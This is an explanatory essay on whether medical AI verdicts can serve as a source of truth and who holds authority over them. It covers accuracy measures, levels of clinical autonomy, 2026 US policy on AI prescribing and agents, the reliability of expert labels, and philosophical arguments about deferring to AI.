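# Can a medical AI system be the source of truth for clinical decisions, and who should have authority over its verdicts?

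## What it means to treat an AI verdict as authoritative

Medical artificial intelligence is software that takes in information about a patient (a scan, blood results, a typed complaint) and produces a diagnosis, a risk estimate, a recommendation or, in a few cases, a prescription that would otherwise come from a doctor. Developers make most such systems by training a statistical model on many past cases. By 2026 three-quarters of US health systems reported using at least one AI application, up from 59 percent a year earlier, according to the online chapter *Clinical Domain*. The figure does not separate software that types up doctors' notes from software that reads scans.

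An AI system's verdict is its output about a particular patient. The verdict becomes a source of truth when people correct everything else to match it, including a doctor's contrary opinion. Laboratory results already have something close to this standing. A doctor who doubts a high potassium reading will order a second test rather than write a lower number in the chart. The dispute over medical AI is about whether a diagnosis or treatment recommendation from software should ever have the same standing, and who may overrule it: the doctor, the patient, the hospital, a regulator, a licensing board or the company that built it.

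### What the systems put out

An image classifier takes a picture, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and outputs a label or a score, often with a box around the suspicious area. In some radiology departments, the software produces a preliminary reading before the radiologist opens the day's queue.

A risk score is a number that software calculates from the patient's record. Many emergency departments use one for sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection. The model uses readings such as heart rate, temperature and blood results to estimate the probability that the patient has sepsis or will soon develop it. The hospital picks a threshold, and staff get an alert when the score passes it.

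A patient can describe a symptom to a chatbot built on a language model, answer questions about its onset and about other illnesses, and receive a list of likely diagnoses with reasons and next steps. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried a chatbot in primary care and reported a low error rate, according to the trade news site TechTarget.

The first two kinds are much easier to score than the third. A classifier answers one fixed question by choosing from a fixed list of answers. A language model accepts any question and may word its answer differently each time, so someone has to judge whether the answer gives the right diagnosis.

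### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

Suppose a 55-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Her doctors order a scan to look for a blood clot in her lungs. An image classifier marks the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, calls it normal.

Sensitivity and specificity come up in almost every discussion of how far to trust the classifier. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the scan, 200 of them have a clot, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. It flags 180 of the 200 patients with a clot and misses 20. Of the 800 without a clot, it clears 720 and wrongly flags 80. So 180 of its 260 flags, or about 69 percent, are right.

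If the same software is used on 1,000 people of whom only ten have a clot, it flags nine of the ten and 99 of the other 990. Only nine of those 108 flags are right, about 8 percent. The sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but an "abnormal" result has gone from probably right to probably wrong. If a developer quotes those two measures without saying how common the disease was among the people tested, a patient can't tell how likely a flag is to be right.

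Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the classifier labels its flags "69 percent likely" in both groups, it is well calibrated in the first group but badly calibrated in the second, where a doctor who relies on that figure will treat many healthy people.

These measures are averages over a group, and they can change when the group or the setting does. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that the same system may give very different results in different hospitals, depending on staffing, training and resources. A landscape report by the Digital Medicine Society with the American Medical Association similarly concludes that AI can match specialists on defined tasks, but that those results do not consistently hold in ordinary practice. The measures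 also depend on knowing which patients were really ill. Testers determine this with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, an expert panel or the patient's later course, so accuracy figures are only as good as that standard.

### Being believed, deciding and answering for it

The 69 percent figure covers all flagged patients, but a radiologist has cleared the flagged woman in the emergency department. The relevant evidence for her is the record of past disagreements between the software and radiologists. Suppose the hospital followed up the patients in those cases and found the software right two times in three. The software would then have a better claim than the radiologist to be believed about whether she has a clot. This is epistemic authority, the standing to be believed on a question because one is more likely to be right than the person who asks.

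The radiologist, not the software, has decision authority, the recognised right to settle what happens next. Under this hospital's rules the radiologist signs the report, and the signed report stands, so the woman goes home without blood thinners.

If she collapses two days later, someone has to be accountable, which means explaining the decision and bearing the consequences. That might be the hospital, which bought the software, wrote the rule about signed reports and employs the radiologist. It cannot be the software, because it has no licence or money to lose.

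So the software's reading is the most credible, the radiologist has the right to decide, and the hospital is accountable for the result. Any of these can change without the others. If the hospital rewrites its rule so that every flag leads to treatment, the radiologist loses decision authority, though nobody's accuracy has changed. If the follow-up had supported the radiologist instead, the radiologist's reading would have been more credible under the same rule. The woman also has decision authority, but over whether she takes blood thinners, which she may refuse whatever the report says.

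Public argument about medical AI often confuses being correct with having the authority to decide. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in autumn 2026 that AI is "much better informed than any doctor in the country", as a KFF Health News investigation reported in CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials*. If he is right, that would be a reason to believe the software. Letting it prescribe requires a further premise, roughly that whoever is more often right should decide, and people can reject that premise without disputing any accuracy figures. People make the reverse mistake when they assume that a doctor is correct about a particular scan because a medical licence gives the doctor the right to decide.

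John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, complained in the same investigation that "There's no liability if these tools get things wrong." His complaint is about accountability, and it would stand even if the tools were very accurate. The AMA also worries, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA In Flux* (2026), that physicians may take the blame for harm even when they had no adequate way to oversee or override an AI system, which would leave them with accountability but no decision authority.

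### How much the clinician hands over

Decision authority comes in degrees. A system may inform a clinician, recommend an action, act unless someone stops it, or act alone. Asking what happens to the patient if the clinician does nothing helps tell these apart.

Some AI systems inform clinicians. OpenEvidence, for example, answers their medical questions, and TechTarget reports that early-career clinicians rely on it most. Other systems recommend an answer for a particular patient, such as a preliminary reading of a scan. Neither kind acts on its own output. Both are decision support, which means software that advises a clinician, who then decides.

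Examples of the other two are harder to find. The nearest is an acne app from the New York company Nolla Health, which began prescribing to patients in Utah on 5 October 2026, after the state waived its requirement for a licensed prescriber. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their face and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, uses the score and the history to pick one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it is sent. For the next 400, a physician reviews each one afterwards, in a weekly review. From then on, a physician spot-checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month.

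The middle stage most resembles a system that acts unless stopped, and the last stage most resembles one that acts alone. The fit is loose because a weekly review may well come after the patient has started using the cream, so the physician can correct an error but has no real chance to prevent it. No person writes the prescriptions, but each carries a clinician's name, which wrongly suggests that a clinician made the decision.

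Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a finer scale with five levels. The lowest two are informational support (A0) and advice (A1). At A2, the software prepares an order ready for release, but a human must first give explicit, informed authorisation for that case. At A3, it acts within set bounds without anyone authorising the individual case. At A4, which they call adaptive autonomous management, it has the most freedom. The important line is between A2 and A3, and it separates Nolla's first 100 patients from all the later ones.

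There is no separate level here for a system that acts unless a doctor stops it, and that seems right. If a busy doctor doesn't respond, an order that needs approval is held, while an order the doctor can only stop goes ahead. A system that acts unless stopped is already autonomous, in the sense that its verdict takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case.

Liu and Liu also assign levels to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a piece of software. Nolla's app shows why, since the timing of physician review differs between its stages. Their scale is a proposed way to classify systems, and they are clear that a level does not establish safety. They also do not treat A4 as the goal, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food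 and Drug Administration (FDA) suggested a similar range, from informing to fully autonomous action, in an August 2026 discussion paper.

### The push for independent "AI doctors" in 2026

Most medical AI in late 2026 gave advice, and very little of it acted alone. Neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*, a mid-2026 Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review. Hospital practice may have been looser than the law. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) wrote in *Future of Health Care* in October that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, were taking on increasingly complex roles in hospitals, often without safety checks.

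Federal officials wanted more independence for these systems. Amy Gleason, an adviser to Kennedy, told the Post that the administration was working on a way to regulate independent AI doctors, and she compared the change to the slow arrival of self-driving cars. She had understandably been persuaded by the experience of her daughter, who uploaded 16 years of medical records to ChatGPT. The chatbot named a different illness from the one her daughter's doctors had diagnosed, and the new assessment got her daughter into a clinical trial. One case does not show how often such verdicts are right, and the published account does not establish that this one was.

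The most ambitious federal project is ADVOCATE, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research. On 9 September 2026 ARPA-H announced awards of up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million programme. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, will build AI agents that look after heart-failure patients between visits. They must submit their agents for FDA authorisation within 24 months. According to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*, Stanford will build a second AI system to supervise the agents, and Duke and Kaiser Permanente will test and deploy them.

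These agents are meant to adjust medication, diet, exercise and appointments on their own. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the programme, said in a webinar covered in TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push* that he wants a technology that can do essentially everything a clinician can do over the phone. ARPA-H concedes on its programme page, *ADVOCATE*, that there is currently no clear way to ensure that clinical agents work safely and consistently at scale. Its proposed remedy is the supervising AI, but it would also need a way to ensure that the supervisor works safely and consistently.

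Two of the three companies do not plan to leave clinical decisions to a language model. Atman Health (2026) says that language models will read records and talk to patients, while a separate engine applies explicit criteria written by cardiologists. Updoc likewise puts a set of rules built by clinicians between the conversation and any action. In designs like these, no doctor takes part in the individual case, but much of the reason to believe the verdict is still that doctors wrote the rules.

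The push also involves payment. In July, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs federal health insurance for older and poorer Americans, launched a ten-year programme named ACCESS. The programme covers technology-based care of chronic illnesses such as diabetes, hypertension and depression, and bases its payments on results. More than 150 organisations were accepted for the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* (2026). In September the agency extended the programme to further conditions, according to Landi's *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (2026).

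On 13 November CMS released a roadmap for clinical "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI of any kind. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* stresses that the document is not binding and does not require anyone to adopt AI. CMS wants to replace state-by-state rules with a national standard and to begin with low-risk uses. AI would get more autonomy later if the evidence supports it, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026).

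The roadmap's test for safety and effectiveness is "better than today", which depends on the care a patient can get now. ARPA-H points out that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. A heart-failure patient in one of them may have no specialist care at all, so an agent could improve her care while being clearly worse than a cardiologist. That might be an excellent reason to offer her the agent, but it wouldn't give a cardiologist elsewhere any reason to defer to it.

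Jewett reports in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* that some officials inside the health department think the deployment is moving too fast for the evidence. At an industry event in Washington in September, Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president who now works for the medical AI company Aidoc, described patients who come in for a routine refill and turn out to have a tremor or another problem that makes the refill unsafe that day. An autonomous system cannot account for a tremor that nobody has recorded in its input. Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine replied that where AI has already shown strong performance, as in image analysis, having a physician review every verdict may cause delay and reduce the benefit. Both could be right, since a refill and a scan are different tasks, and a system that receives the whole image may still have very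 little information about the patient.

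## What makes a diagnosis correct

The invented hospital in the last section could find out whether its software or its radiologists had been right, because a blood clot leaves evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the first scan. Another kind of scan may show the clot, or the patient may get worse. Many diagnoses can't be checked this way. A doctor's opinion can then be tested only against another doctor's, so it is hard to say what it would mean for software to be right when the doctors are wrong.

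### Where the right answer comes from

A developer who wants software to find pneumonia typically collects thousands of chest X-rays and pays radiologists to label each one. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The developer holds back some of the labelled X-rays and later tests the model on them, so the same radiologists' opinions are used both to train the model and to test it.

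Machine-learning researchers call such labels "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) note in *Position* that in remote sensing the term meant direct measurement at ground level, as opposed to interpretation of an image taken from far away. In medical AI it means nearly the opposite, since the ground truth is very often an expert's interpretation of an image.

One expert's label records what that expert thought on that day. A panel that votes or discusses the case corrects one reader's slips, but its consensus is still only what several experts agreed to, and it keeps any mistake they all learned in training.

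A biopsy adds new information because the pathologist examines tissue rather than an image. It can show that a shadow on a mammogram is cancer. But a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue, so the result used to check the radiologist's reading is also an expert label. Some biopsies also don't settle whether a lesion is cancer. In *An NLP-Driven Framework for Automated Radiology–Pathology Concordance Assessment in Breast Biopsy*, 46 of 766 biopsies (6.0 percent) contained lesions of uncertain malignant potential, which call for a repeat biopsy, surgery or other follow-up.

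The patient's later outcome is the test of a diagnosis that depends least on anyone's opinion. But it takes years to observe, and treatment interferes with it. If a surgeon removes a suspicious lump, nobody learns what the lump would have done. The outcome may also leave the original question open. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 specialists re-read ten breast biopsies on which local pathologists had failed to agree. Doctors had since removed more tissue from each site and found it benign, and each woman's next mammogram was normal. This is good evidence that the women did not have cancer, but it does not show whether the first samples contained abnormal cells, since the first biopsy may have removed them all.

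Sometimes a committee defines what counts as a correct diagnosis. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood sugar passes an agreed level. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a cancer of the antibody-producing plasma cells in bone marrow. The World Health Organization's 2022 criteria require at least 10 percent clonal plasma cells, meaning cells descended from one abnormal ancestor. Doctors can use a threshold like this to establish whether a patient meets the definition, but the committee needs evidence of what happens to patients above and below it to argue that 10 percent is a better choice than 9 or 12.

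### How far experts disagree

Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies, one slide per biopsy, from a pool of 240. Three internationally known specialists had already read all 240 separately and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. The pathologists matched that diagnosis in 75.3 percent of their 6,900 readings. The rate was 96 percent for invasive cancer, 84 percent for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not left the milk ducts), and 48 percent for atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer).

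The design probably produced more disagreement than ordinary practice would, because the pool had far more difficult cases than a normal week's work and nobody could order another slide or ask a colleague. But the panel's three members independently reached the same diagnosis on only 75 percent of the cases. There was also no evidence that their labels predicted the women's outcomes any better than the ordinary pathologists' labels did. The 75.3 percent is therefore a rate of agreement with three respected people, and calling it accuracy assumes that they were right.

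Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who re-read biopsies after a six-month gap repeated their diagnosis 92 percent of the time for invasive cancer but only 53 percent for atypia. Researchers nonetheless use panels of pathologists to evaluate software. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* used the consensus of three pathologists on 240 breast slides as its reference standard.

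To evaluate a chatbot, the experts have to judge free text. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing language models. Physicians mark whether a model's reply meets a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, which 186 physicians had given to 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the combinations.

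Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks, so a few harsh markers did not cause the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent, and neither factor explained the remaining 81.8 percent. Physicians disagreed 28.0 percent of the time when a conversation was ambiguously phrased or lacked information a doctor would need. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they disagreed 13.4 percent of the time, almost the same rate as for conversations with no uncertainty (13.2 percent).

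This result is surprising, but it is limited evidence about diagnosis because the physicians were marking replies, not diagnosing patients. Two of them might agree that a reply rightly admits uncertainty while disagreeing entirely about what the patient has. Most combinations also had only two markers, and the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Still, the result suggests that some disagreement would go away if doctors had better information, and that kind of disagreement is no reason to think there was never a right answer.

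Without assuming a single right answer, one can ask whether software differs from doctors more than doctors differ from each other. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin et al., 2025) compares AI diagnoses with those that seven resident physicians suggested for 360 patient chats. The physicians often differed more from one another than from the AI. Similarly, reviewers in Utah's prescription pilot agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This kind of comparison measures how closely software agrees with doctors, so a system that always gives the most conventional answer will score very well. In half of the chats, one expert played a patient with a disease fixed in advance, which provided something like an answer key, but the scores compare the models only with the seven physicians.

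### What software learns from expert labels

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months in the radiology department of a major US hospital. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also practised radiology, as they assessed five AI tools. All five had high accuracy scores against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the department tried them out.

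According to the researchers, a label records an expert's conclusion (know-what) but not the practical skill used to reach it (know-how). One of the tools estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by finding the closest match in a medical atlas, but there are several atlases, and two radiologists, or the same one on different days, may arrive at different ages. A label of "eight years and three months" does not show any of this, and little further testing could establish which age was right. Another tool classified areas on a single mammogram as malignant or benign. Radiologists making that judgment draw on many other sources of information and can send the patient for a biopsy.

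This was one department, and disappointing trials can have more ordinary causes, such as a different scanner or mix of patients. But the accuracy figures made the tools look worth buying, and they could not have revealed problems with the labels. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) later observed that people had become alert to unrepresentative training data but said surprisingly little about the quality of the labels.

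Gitau goes further and treats the labels as professional convention. Plasma cells range in appearance from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced haematologists classify the borderline ones differently. Gitau argues that when two of them disagree, neither is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a shared standard that nobody has fully written down. If one person labels the cells, the model learns that person's version. If several people vote, the training data include only the majority label, with no sign that the cell was borderline. A score of 94 percent then measures how often the model matches the standard, which may differ from how often it is right about the patient's disease.

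A few borderline cells can change a diagnosis. Suppose two haematologists examine the same 500 marrow cells and agree that 47 are clonal plasma cells, but only one of them counts another five. Their results are 9.4 percent and 10.4 percent, and only the higher one meets the 10 percent criterion. Gitau believes that disagreements change the diagnosis in a non-trivial proportion of cases but gives no rate for marrow smears.

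Gitau prefers to keep the disagreement in the data. If three labellers out of five see a plasma cell, the label can be "60 percent plasma cell", and the software can decline to classify cells on which its confidence is low. That seems sensible. Gitau also concludes, more ambitiously, that correctness in this sense means agreement with a professional standard rather than correspondence with a reality independent of anyone's judgement. This is plausible for the label on a borderline cell but less convincing for the patient, because whether her bones weaken doesn't depend on what haematologists agree to call her cells.

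Pathologists identify cancer by how cells look, but people fear it because of what it does, and some growths that look like cancer would never have caused any trouble. Doctors call finding such a growth overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed growth meets the pathological criteria for the disease, according to *Lost in digitization*, so it differs from a false positive, which further investigation can expose as an error. Adamson and Welch raised the lack of a firm standard for what counts as cancer as a problem for AI diagnosis. Software trained on pathologists' labels could become excellent at finding what pathologists call cancer and still lead more people to have unnecessary treatment. Its accuracy score would not reveal this, because each overdiagnosis would count as a success.

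### The arithmetic of imperfect labels

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, each with a yes/no question. The labels are right on 900 cases and the system is right on 950, and its errors are independent of the labellers' errors. The system matches 855 of the 900 correct labels. Of the 100 cases with wrong labels, it gets 95 right and is marked wrong on all of them. On the other five, the system is wrong but is marked right, because with only two possible answers its wrong answer matches the wrong label. It scores 860 out of 1,000, or 86 percent, although its true accuracy is 95 percent.

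When some of the labels in a test set are wrong, a less accurate system can get a higher score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are mislabelled. A system that diagnosed every case correctly would score 90 percent, because its answers to the mislabelled cases would be marked wrong. A system that reproduced all of the labellers' errors would score 100 percent but diagnose only 900 cases correctly.

If the labels are right with probability *q* and the system with probability *a*, the system's expected score is *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). If *q* is known to be 0.9, a score of 86 percent implies a true accuracy of 95 percent. But finding *q* requires a better standard than the labels, and errors are rarely independent, since a hard case tends to be hard for everyone. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation by Chen and colleagues that if labels are only 70 percent reproducible, an AI system's agreement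 with them can fall anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. The range is the same if the labels and the system are each right 70 percent of the time, because they agree on every case if they err on the same cases and on only 40 percent if their errors never overlap.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* how disagreement among experts affects comparisons with doctors. They assume that a doctor's chance of matching the majority label equals the share of experts who voted for it. If five experts split three to two, a sixth doctor should match the majority 60 percent of the time. On 100 such cases, that doctor has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80 labels.

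Elangovan and colleagues checked the assumption on 500 chest X-rays, which five radiologists had labelled and three others had read. The three averaged 95 percent accuracy on findings where the labellers agreed and 63 percent where the labellers split three to two. On a score that penalises both missed findings and false alarms, the radiologists beat two recent models by more than 22 points out of 100 at spotting medical devices, such as tubes, when the labellers agreed, but the models scored slightly higher when the labellers split. A single overall score mixes these cases and can make weak software appear to perform as well as an expert, so Elangovan and colleagues want results reported separately by level of agreement.

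### Whether an AI system can correct the profession

According to one argument, an AI system can never correct the medical profession if doctors' opinions are the standard, because it can at best match doctors and any disagreement will count as its error. Högberg and colleagues call it a conundrum to train and test a system on human labels when the aim is to surpass the humans.

The claim is too strong even for software trained only on doctors' labels. Some labelling mistakes are random, as when a tired radiologist misses something at the end of a shift, and contain no pattern for the model to learn. With enough cases, the model will tend towards the answer that labellers usually give for that kind of case, and if they are usually right, it can become more accurate than any of them. It would still score at most about 90 percent against labels that are 90 percent right, so its developers would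 need another standard to prove the improvement. But the model will also learn systematic mistakes, such as a wrong rule that every labeller learned from the same textbook, and more labels from the same people won't correct them.

Developers can keep a model from repeating a mistake that doctors share by training it on something other than doctors' opinions. The best example is knee arthritis. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, and the difference largely remains among patients with the same X-ray grade. One possible explanation was that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. Another was that the grading system, which is based on decades-old work on white British populations, may have missed something in the knee that causes pain.

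A team of computer scientists, economists and a public health researcher trained a neural network on about 25,000 knee X-rays. They labeled each knee with the pain the patient reported, not the radiologist's standard grade, and then tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. The network's score accounted for 43 percent of the pain gap between Black patients and other patients, compared with 9 percent for the standard grade. According to National Academies slides on the study, if an image of the knee predicts the pain, then the pain is in the knee. Such studies are rare, according to the same slides, because hospitals have plenty of X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays matched with patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find.

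The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, which suggests it had not just learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predict more pain accordingly. A serious limitation is that it explained only 16 percent of the overall variation in pain, against 10 percent for the grade, and nobody could say which features of the knee it was using. The team also had no evidence on whether patients with high scores would do better after surgery, so the study gives a good reason to doubt the grade but does not yet justify operating on anyone because of their score.

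It does refute the claim that software can never correct the profession. Patients may misreport their pain, but their reports could expose a gap in the radiologists' grading because patients don't make the same mistakes as radiologists.

Replacing expert opinion with recorded facts can also cause serious errors. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues found that using health costs as the measure in an algorithm for allocating health resources may put Black patients at a disadvantage. Costs measure the care a patient received, not how ill the patient was, even though they are recorded exactly and need no expert interpretation. If two people are equally ill and one can't get appointments, that person has lower costs, so the algorithm treats them as healthier. Checking the labels for errors would not reveal the problem,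 because every bill could be correct.

### Questions with an answer outside the profession

Högberg and colleagues hold that every ground truth is a human construction, even a direct measurement, because somebody chose what to measure and how. One of their examples suggests a limit to this claim. A widely used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and somebody chose to label those of unknown edibility "poisonous". But nobody chooses whether a particular mushroom makes people ill, and the label could be checked against what happens to people who eat it.

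Some medical questions have answers that the entire profession could get wrong, such as whether there is a clot in an artery, whether a patient will be alive in a year and whether her knee hurts. Software can show that doctors are mistaken about these questions if someone checks its answers against a record that does not come from the doctors' own readings.

By contrast, whether a borderline cell counts as atypical depends on how pathologists have defined their categories. If software disagrees with all of them about such a cell, it has either misapplied their category or applied a different one, and no further fact about the cell could prove it right. A diabetes diagnosis depends on both a measurement of the patient's blood sugar, which a laboratory can get wrong, and a convention about what level counts as diabetes.

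There is usually a factual question behind conventions of this kind, so they are not arbitrary. Pathologists care about atypia because it raises a woman's risk of later cancer, and they don't decide whether she develops it. A system trained on decades of follow-up might predict cancer better than their category does. That would be a strong reason to redraw the category, just as the knee study is a reason to revise the grade. But people would still have to decide where to draw the new line, based on how much risk they think is enough to call a disease and treat.

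## Whether a machine can be an expert one ought to believe

Software can be right about a patient when doctors are wrong, at least on questions whose answers don't depend on what doctors think. But a doctor who disagrees with the software during a shift can't look up the answer. She may know only how often she and the software have each been right before.

In an invented example, a hospital has checked several years of lung scans against later tests. Its clot-detecting software was right on 90 percent of them and its radiologists on 84 percent. A radiologist who knows these figures sees no clot on a new scan, then learns that the software has flagged one. Some philosophers think she should give up her own view and believe there is a clot.

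### The argument for deference

Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own. The argument for it is short:

1. On this question, the software is more reliable than the doctor.
2. A rational person who knows that one source is more reliable than another on a question follows the more reliable source.
3. So the doctor should adopt the software's verdict.

According to *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025), Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors are obliged to defer to AI tools that outperform them at tasks such as diagnosis.

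The conclusion is about what to believe and leaves open what to do. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the example of an algorithm that predicts a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two physicians may both believe the prediction, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

The premise about reliability needs more evidence than a single accuracy figure. Software that beats the average radiologist may still be worse than the best one, and it may be better at finding large clots than small ones. Doctors also have a bad reason for rejecting the premise, which is overconfidence. London observes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods. A radiologist's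 feeling that she is an exception to the hospital's figures is therefore weak evidence that she is.

The premise about rationality leaves unclear whether the radiologist should discard her own reading of the scan entirely or keep it as a reason that carries some weight against the flag.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Preemption is the view that she should discard it. It comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz holds that people have reason to accept an authority if following its directives would help them comply with the reasons that already apply to them better than judging for themselves would. The directives then replace their own assessment. Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in a 2012 book. On her thesis, as Jäger (2015) puts it in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, someone who realises that an authority believes something should adopt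 the belief and replace all their previous reasons with the fact that the authority believes it.

Defenders of preemption argue from track records. If the radiologist always adopts the software's answer, she will be right 90 percent of the time. If she sticks to her own reading in half of the cases, chosen at random, she will be right 87 percent of the time, halfway between the software's 90 percent and her own 84 percent. More generally, if she sticks to her own reading in a share *s* of cases, her expected accuracy is 90 − 6*s* percent, which is highest when *s* is zero. She can beat 90 percent only by picking out cases in which she is more likely than the software to be right, and nothing in the overall figures suggests that she can.

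In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a more limited version and give a better reason for it. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically gains reason to think that the authority has already evaluated her own evidence, and has done so better than she did. She should then stop relying on that evidence directly. The radiologist and the software looked at the same scan. If the software reads such scans better, her impression is a worse evaluation of evidence it has already taken into account.

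The track-record argument goes too far because it treats every disagreement alike. A radiologist and the software make different mistakes on the same image, so her reading still carries some information, which can change the answer. In the first section's example, where one patient in five had a clot, the software flagged 180 patients who had one and 80 who didn't. Suppose the radiologist is right on 84 percent of scans with a clot and 84 percent of those without, and that her mistakes are independent of the software's. She will see no clot in about 29 of the 180 and about 67 of the 80, so a flagged patient whose scan she reads as clear has only about a 30 percent chance of having a clot. If half of all patients had clots, the chance would be about 63 percent, and the software would be more likely to be right than she would. The chance would also rise if she and the software tended to make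 the same mistakes.

Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees with Zagzebski that an authority's view preempts but argues that the justification she takes from Raz fails for belief, because political and epistemic authority differ. For example, a rule to drive on the left is worth following because everyone else follows it, but the belief that a patient has a clot gains nothing from being popular.

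Absurd verdicts are another problem. Suppose the software reports a clot in the left lung of a woman who had that lung removed last year. Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, holds that laypeople should not use their own reasons about a field's subject matter against expert testimony in that field, and should not reject a judgement merely because it seems outrageous. He adds that this rule leaves them other ways to reject some outrageous judgements. That may be good advice for laypeople, but a radiologist isn't one. She has many relevant reasons of her own, so she would lose much more than her patient by following a rule to ignore such reasons.

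### Weighing the software's verdict with other evidence

Lange (2025) applies the debate to software in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defining an artificial epistemic authority as an AI system that plays a role similar to that of a human authority. Lange takes the underlying definition of authority from Jäger. Under that definition, something is an authority for a doctor in a given field, at a given time and for a given goal, if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach that goal because it is in a substantially better position than she is to do so.

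Some philosophers object that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange replies that AI systems plainly serve as authorities already, so we should reject definitions that exclude them. This reply is unconvincing, because anyone who holds such a definition will deny that AI systems plainly serve as authorities. But the label matters little, because the radiologist needs to know whether to believe the flag, whatever she calls its source.

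Lange rejects preemption for AI, partly because an authority may lack a reason that the user has. Doctors who see an impressive record, but can't see how the software works, may assume that it has already considered everything they know. This assumption can lead to serious errors. Using the same invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of the 180 flagged patients with a clot, and 30 percent of the 80 without one, already take blood thinners, and that the software never receives the medication list. Among flagged patients on blood thinners, 18 have a clot and 24 don't, so their chance of a clot is 43 percent, compared with 69 percent for all flagged patients.

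A radiologist who replaces all her reasons with the software's flag will disregard the medication list and believe the wrong figure. This seems to refute Zagzebski's version of preemption, but it doesn't count against Constantin and Grundmann's reasoning, because the software never evaluated the list.

Lange's other objections are less convincing when applied to a classifier. One is that people who have learned to trust a bad authority find it hard to notice, and that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. This is a fair worry about a fluent chatbot, but a classifier's well-calibrated score of 55 percent can warn a doctor as hesitation would, and a hospital can count the classifier's errors. Another objection is that a doctor who replaces her own reasons with a label no longer understands why she believes what she does. That is a real loss, but the label may still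 be correct.

Lange prefers a total evidence view, in which the software's output joins the doctor's other reasons and does not replace them. In practice, the doctor should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees;
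- the doctor has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

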